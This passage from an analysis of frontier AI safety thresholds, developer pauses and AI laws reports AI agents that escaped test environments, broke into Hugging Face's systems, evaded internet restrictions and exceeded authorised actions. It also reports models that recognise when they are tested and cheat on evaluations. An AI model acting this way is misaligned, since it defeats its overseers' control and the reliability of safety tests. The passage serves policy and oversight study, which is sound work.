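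OpenAI also accepted limits on its product, initially offering the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. A company that cared only about sales would not have chosen this. OpenAI did not invoke its clause on rivals in *Path to Astra*, so this escape clause, which critics had attacked in 2025, played no visible part in the decision.

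There was also a dispute about who at OpenAI was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a few weeks before the warning about Astra, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let each project resume after checking the security arrangements.

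OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

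OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, it linked the two-week pause to the incident. The reasons for the monitoring are easier to separate because OpenAI introduced it in two steps. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever their level under the framework. On 7 August, when it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools. The threshold explains the second step, and the incident probably explains most of the first.

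The framework's strictest rules did not cover the model behind the July incident. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so nothing had obliged the company to halt development of the model involved in the incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. That may well be true of its long-term plans, but it is less convincing for a two-week pause that the company itself dates from the incident.

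In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

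By November OpenAI was describing such pauses as a way of managing its pace when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It is hard to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a threshold. The 2025 framework requires evidence that a highly capable model is unlikely to cause severe harm by acting on its own, but it sets no figure for how often a model must obey its instructions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has failed a fixed standard or has made managers uneasy.

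### Which pauses came from a threshold

The table sorts the main events by how they relate to a published threshold.

| Relation to a threshold | Date | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
| Kept at a cost, on a lenient reading | August–September 2026 | OpenAI paused some work on Astra, then restricted its cybersecurity functions |
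| Altered before it would bind | April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to a rival |
| Altered before it would bind | May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard |
| Altered before it would bind | February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause |
| Altered before it would bind | July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research |
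| Restraint that no threshold required | Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| Restraint that no threshold required | September 2026 | OpenAI paused training again |
| Unclear | August 2026 | OpenAI held back its largest training run |
| Unclear | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic would say that its July change clarified a definition, and OpenAI would say that its clause on rivals made the framework more realistic. The pattern does not depend on either case. Both companies carried out the responses they could manage, and Anthropic removed the most burdensome one, an open-ended pause, before any model had triggered it.

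OpenAI's decision on 7 August to stop the Astra work that did not meet its new controls is the only pause with a threshold as its stated trigger. The threshold determined which model would get the strictest treatment, but a break-in also had an influence, because OpenAI was designing that treatment a few weeks after the break-in had shown what its existing controls could miss. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have accepted weaker controls and lost less time.

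Outside pressure is harder to separate from either cause. Axios noted that the big developers were under increased scrutiny after their models had escaped from test environments, and a company in that position has reason to be seen slowing down. Restraint does not always require an accident, however. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, it said that no safety or security problem had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its rivals had slowed down by then, so waiting was less of a disadvantage.

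Other developers offer fewer cases of this kind. Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of Anthropic adopting its own. Its chief executive has suggested, according to Semafor, that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators, so Google DeepMind would probably find a long pause as difficult as Anthropic expects to. Meta scored at least 60% on its White House commitments but zero on protecting its model weights. xAI did not sign those commitments, and its own framework has no conditions for halting development, so it could keep training after crossing all its thresholds without breaking a promise to stop.

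Claude Opus 4 remains the clearest case of a threshold changing a developer's behaviour. Anthropic applied the new safeguards in May 2025, when the threat of federal regulation was low and no break-in had alarmed the industry, so the threshold is the most plausible reason for the timing. The company had also been preparing for seven months, and it could release the model as soon as the safeguards were in place.

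## What the laws on frontier AI require and who chooses the threshold

Anthropic wrote the rule under which it protected Claude Opus 4, and was free to change it. Several governments now have laws on frontier AI, but most of these laws still leave developers to write such rules themselves. A typical law applies to developers above a compute threshold and requires them to choose their own capability thresholds, publish them and keep to them.

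### What each law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model the same way if it used less compute but is just as capable.

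Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their weights. The Act does not name a capability that makes a model too dangerous to sell. Under the Code of Practice, signatories define their own risk tiers and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

However, the Commission has been able to overrule that judgement since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

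California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition establishes which dangers the framework must address, but it doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be before a developer has to stop.

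In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It requires developers to publish their safety plans but omits the ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California's legislature had passed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

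Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A federal bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as closely related.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The government set the compute threshold by decree at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

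| Law | Who is covered | Who picks the danger line | Can the enforcer block a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | The developer, subject to the Commission's judgement | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | The developer | No | $1 million per violation |
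| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | The developer | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 that also meet the decree's other criteria | The developer | Only by ordering it to stop breaking the Act | 30 million won |

### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

Before 2026, a Californian developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly its reputation. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek a penalty for either violation.

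The $1 million penalty is small. The developer in the earlier example, which loses $0.5 billion for each week it pauses, would lose that much in about 20 minutes. No company would keep to a three-week pause to avoid it. The law probably has more effect through what comes with a penalty, such as a public finding that the company broke its word, which customers and investors may take more seriously than a critic's accusation. A European fine of €1.5 billion, by contrast, would outweigh the cost of a short pause even without any public reaction.

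Legal duties also give companies a reason to promise less. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late, and the only consequence was that it had to admit the delay. A developer that put the same schedule into its Californian framework could face a penalty for the same delay. If it had a 10% chance of missing each of four deadlines in a year, it would expect 0.4 violations and up to $400,000 in penalties. That sum is trivial for a large company, but its lawyers have no reason to accept any liability for a promise that the law does not require. The company could avoid the risk by promising to test "at appropriate intervals" instead.

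SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects that a framework must cover, including the developer's thresholds, its security for model weights and its plans for serious incidents. But the contents do not need the state's approval, so a developer can comply by covering every subject in general terms.

A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for it within 30 days after the change, so a developer about to cross a threshold can still raise the threshold first and explain later. The law therefore penalizes developers for breaking their commitments but leaves it almost as easy as before to amend them instead. Requiring an explanation has some value, since a false reason would itself be a misleading statement about how the company manages risk.

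### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that sets out how it meets California's SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, which it said would describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a list that closely follows the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It has a series of capability tiers for each danger and describes how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains commitments that the statute does not require, such as a threshold for automated AI research, conditional promises to delay a model, and a rule that at least 200 employees must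 see the complete risk reports.

thezvi takes a dim view of the arrangement. He cites it as proof that Anthropic will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real", and he expects companies to treat any legal duty to report risks the same way. His underlying worry is that a careless company could satisfy the statute with a document that has no influence on its decisions.

Anthropic may have a more innocent reason for keeping its legal document separate from its voluntary policy. It revised the policy several times in 2026, partly to correct definitions that did not work. If it could be penalised for breaking any statement in the policy, it would have reason to remove the more ambitious ones, and the public would know less about its intentions. A separate legal document lets it keep those statements. But the separation also means that SB 53 doesn't oblige Anthropic to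 keep the promises people care about most, such as those to delay a model.

SB 53 bans misleading statements wherever a developer makes them, which makes voluntary promises somewhat more truthful but not binding. California could seek a penalty if Anthropic falsely claimed in a blog post that it had delayed a model until its safeguards were ready. It probably could not if Anthropic promised to delay a future model and later changed its mind, unless the promise was misleading when made.

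OpenAI now divides its commitments in a similar way, between its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53 by not following the Preparedness Framework. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI also had to explain how it would meet the European requirements that the Commission would begin enforcing in August.

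### Enforcement so far

That accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Fortune reported that a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines and might become the first test of the law.

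The dispute shows how a vague framework benefits a developer once it has legal force. Both sides agreed that the model had reached the High level and that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards in question. They disagreed about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. A court would have to decide whether the company's reading was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that the model was safe.

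California's largest case against a frontier developer followed the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), he said that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office complained that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

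The suit rests on general California laws that long predate frontier models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, but a breach of another statute could support the first because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices.

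The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models while testing them, although it had assured the public that the tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. He objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something that every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

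The state is seeking $2,500 in penalties from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person the company misled as a separate violation. The state is also asking for injunctions, which could matter more than the money because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

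Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several developers, including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That order would be far stricter than anything in SB 53. No statute sets a threshold for lifting it, so a judge would have to decide the conditions.

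The European Commission can start with a request for information. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can therefore punish concealment without proving that a model was dangerous, which would be much harder.

### Why operations are a poor trigger

These laws cover developers based on how much compute they use, because developers can calculate this before training begins. A law that covered only models with dangerous capabilities would not apply until someone had tested for those capabilities. But the same amount of compute produces different capabilities at different times.

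Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that required 10^26 operations in January 2026 would require 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, far below the American threshold.

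A Chinese model offers a concrete case. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that makes

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 beat that model on many standard tests with about a sixth of the compute, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

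More compute does not always mean a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because the company focused more on the later stages of training.

Developers can also add capability after the main training run. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or to check several answers before choosing one. Most of the techniques raised test scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some raised them more than using twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning a model to use these techniques typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

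SB 53 partly addresses this problem by also counting the operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations comes under the law if the developer adds reinforcement learning worth 2 × 10^25. But a technique that makes a model much more useful with little compute adds almost nothing to the count, and neither does letting the model think for longer when somebody uses it. The improvement may also come from a different company. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute, and many effective modifications use far less.

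A developer may also deliberately stay just below the threshold. One that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by 5% and lose very little capability. Firms respond to other thresholds this way. French employers take on many extra duties when they reach 50 workers, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

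The leading AI companies probably have little temptation to stay below the threshold at present. They want to train much larger models, and the duties they would escape mostly involve publishing documents they already publish. The temptation is stronger for a company some way behind the leaders, which could save on legal fees without giving up its plans. If a law ever forbade training above a certain number of operations, or made developers wait for permission, the leaders would also have good reason to stay below that number and concentrate on efficiency.

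Compute also doesn't reflect what a developer trained the model to do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A small model trained on the genetics of viruses could be more dangerous than a very large one that writes advertisements. The European rules let an official add a model by name, which handles such cases better than any single number, provided the official hears about the model in time.

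### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency order

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main proposal in Congress, keeps the American compute threshold and adds a power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft that they had split into 11 bills to suit the House's committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

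The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers, which have had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would have to publish a framework and comply with it. "Very large" developers, which have had revenue above $5 billion over the same period and have spent at least $10 billion, would also need continuous review by a licensed outside body.

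Because a developer has to meet both tests, a laboratory that had raised and spent $5 billion without selling anything would not count as large. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish information about any model it released. But it would not need a framework for models it used only in-house, which is how a company with no products is most likely to use them.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute threshold at least every two years. The bill requires this official to consider improvements in efficiency, but allows the official only to raise the threshold. Efficiency improvements are a reason to lower it, since they let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed kept halving every eight months, a developer could build a model in 2028 as capable as the smallest one covered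 in 2026 and have no obligations under the Act, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new law.

Developers would still name their own capability thresholds, but the Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address how developers identify those thresholds. A determined official might use this power to reject thresholds that no model will reach for years. None of the state laws gives anyone a comparable power.

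Under the bill's standard for acceptable risk, outside reviewers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model would pass. But the benefits would go mostly to the developer and its customers, and the damage might fall on people who had never used the model. An aviation regulator would not accept a higher chance of a crash just because the route was profitable for the airline.

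The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", again defined by 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

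A developer that defied an order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, a single violation would cost the developer up to $70 million a week, while obeying the order would cost it $500 million a week in lost sales, so it would still profit by ignoring the order. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives may fear prosecution more than a fine the company pays.

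This mandated threshold is unusual because it has a real response attached. But the word "imminent" restricts it to emergencies. An if-then commitment requires a developer to wait until its protections are ready, even if nobody expects an imminent disaster. The Secretary could not routinely impose such a wait.

### Anthropic's draft and the bills that would ban a capability

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The bill is based on a policy framework the company published in June, which would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Because meeting either threshold is enough, the framework would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act would treat as small.

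The draft makes it harder to stop a model. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release or use, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

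| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
| When the developer can object | After a provisional order, if the danger is too urgent to wait | In court |
| What the order can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release and use |
| Risk required | Imminent, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Near-term, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion |

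A judge is better protected than a cabinet secretary from a president who wants to favour one company or punish another, which is a serious advantage when the government is also a customer of these companies. But going to court takes longer, and an agent that is attacking other computers can do a great deal of harm while lawyers prepare an application. Few judges could also assess evidence about a model's capabilities without expert help. The Secretary's provisional order is better suited to emergencies, and the 45-day limit reduces the scope for abuse.

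Some members of Congress want the statute itself to name the dangerous capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

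This is the clearest attempt so far to write a capability threshold into law, but its definition is hard to apply. A broad reading of parts of it would cover existing products, because companies already use models to speed up their research and OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems without permission. A narrower reading leaves a court or the new agency to decide how much a model must speed up research to count, which Anthropic has struggled to judge for its own models.

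### Whether stronger state laws would survive

A federal law could add to the state laws or replace them. Replacing them, known as pre-emption, would prevent states from enforcing their own rules. Companies favour pre-emption because they would have one set of rules to follow, and states oppose it because they acted first.

The June draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety laws, objecting that the draft turned a floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act as introduced had no such time limit and would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.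 Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November, after the election, with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws would survive if they protect the public more than the federal law does. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. If a federal law allowed ten days, a floor would leave New York's rule in place and override California's, while a ceiling would override both.

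Comparisons will often be harder than this. A state law might impose larger fines but cover fewer companies, and courts would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. A developer operating nationally would in practice follow the strictest rule on each point, which the industry hopes to avoid.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, of which the association counted 131 enacted in 2025. Frontier safety laws can account for little of the total because they are few and apply to a handful of very large companies.

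Attempts to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal one have mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a state AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the bill did not pass.

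Anthropic's position on state laws seems to have changed. Its draft bill, which lawyers described in early November, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. By the end of that month, Dario Amodei was arguing in an essay that thezvi quotes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that compliance with an AI law should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. That would allow suits like California's, in which a court can judge a developer's conduct without relying on the developer's own threshold.

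Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. The revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce a new one in a House with a Democratic majority. Until a federal law passes, American developers can still set their own capability thresholds, and the states can punish them only for ignoring those thresholds, misleading the public or breaking more general laws.

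## Who measures whether a threshold has been crossed

A state can punish a developer for ignoring a threshold only after somebody has established that a model crossed it. AI developers have to infer a dangerous capability from test scores, whereas a futures exchange can read a price exactly. Voluntary and mandated thresholds both depend on that inference, so neither can be more reliable than the tests used to measure it.

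### Missed crossings and false alarms

A test can fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, in which case the developer releases a dangerous model without the protections it needs. It can also raise a false alarm, and the developer then delays a harmless model. Lowering the score that triggers a pause reduces the misses but adds false alarms.

Suppose developers test 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Each pause costs the developer $1.5 billion. A dangerous model that passes the tests does $20 billion of damage on average, but its developer bears only $2 billion of this. These figures and the error rates in the table are invented.

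| Score that triggers a pause | Harmless models paused, of 80 | Dangerous models missed, of 20 | Cost to developers | Cost to everyone, including developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 (50%) | 1 (5%) | $90.5 billion | $108.5 billion |
| Middle | 12 (15%) | 3 (15%) | $49.5 billion | $103.5 billion |
| High | 4 (5%) | 10 (50%) | $41 billion | $221 billion |

With the middle trigger, developers pause 12 harmless models and 17 dangerous ones at a cost of $43.5 billion, and they pay $6 billion of the damage from the three dangerous models they miss. The high trigger would save developers $8.5 billion but raise the total cost by $117.5 billion. Developers lean towards missing crossings because they pay the full cost of every false alarm but only a tenth of the cost of every miss. If they had to pay for all the damage, they would choose the middle trigger.

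A developer can miss more dangerous models without falsifying anything. Suppose it uses the middle trigger, which catches 85% of dangerous models, but repeats the test after every alarm to make sure, and accepts the second result. If the errors are independent, both tests will catch a dangerous model only 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72% of the time, so the share of misses rises from 15% to 28%. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but checking only the unwelcome ones introduces bias.

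A company can also gain by announcing that its model is dangerous, since this suggests that the model is powerful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype. But developers have little reason to declare a false crossing when doing so would delay or prevent the model's sale.

### Why tests may understate what a model can do

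A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Better instructions, more attempts or better tools may raise the score, and a team that stops early will underestimate the model. Tests of safeguards also depend on effort. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests on the first model. They needed more than seven hours on the second, so a team that tested it for only an afternoon might have concluded that it was secure.

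Outside testers also have to trust what the developer tells them about the model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist about the model and the test conditions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, so its assessment relied partly on OpenAI's answers being accurate.

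Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Anthropic reported in the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that such recognition had become more common.

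A model might deliberately perform badly on tests of whether it has crossed a capability threshold. To check for this, METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, although the check also found many cases of cheating. Such a check works only if the developer shares the reasoning and the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

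Tests also become too easy. Once models complete nearly every task, the score no longer shows whether a model has just reached the threshold or is far beyond it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached this point by the summer of 2026. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before.

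Developers then have to rely more on judgement, which is easier to get wrong. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report, pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's framing and small sample. If one researcher in ten believed that a model could do a colleague's job, there would still be about a one in five chance that a survey of 15 researchers found nobody who thought so.

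Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research shows how much uncertainty can remain even with good data. One of its conditions is that progress has doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

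Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own estimate in November was about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The threshold was also two, so the estimate could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had. Anthropic had reason to prefer the conclusion that it had not, but the evidence did not clearly contradict that conclusion.

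### How a precautionary rule moves the burden of proof

An ordinary rule requires a developer to act if the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, while a precautionary rule requires it to act unless the evidence shows that the model has not. Anthropic applied a precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used the same reasoning when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

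Suppose that scores between the low and high triggers in the example are inconclusive. An ordinary rule lets developers release those models (bottom row of the table), while a precautionary rule makes them pause (top row). Switching from the ordinary rule to the precautionary one reduces the number of dangerous models released from 10 to 1 and increases the number of harmless models paused from 4 to 40.

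The precautionary rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. They have little reason to do so under an ordinary rule, which lets them release a model when the result is unclear. Under the precautionary rule, every unclear result costs them money. If a better test cut false alarms at the low trigger from 50% to 20%, developers would avoid 24 unnecessary pauses and save $36 billion, which would pay for a lot of research on testing.

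METR's review of the February report shows why the burden of proof matters. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An ordinary rule would have allowed the release because nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, while a strict precautionary rule would have delayed it until somebody produced that further evidence.

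The main objection to precaution is that no test can prove a model harmless. A developer that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger may eventually have to act on every model, so the rule has to specify how much doubt is acceptable. Precaution is also easier to justify for a filter on biology questions than for a pause of several months. And if the developer decides for itself whether it has ruled out the danger, it can still be too lenient.

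### The audit experiment in Gujarat

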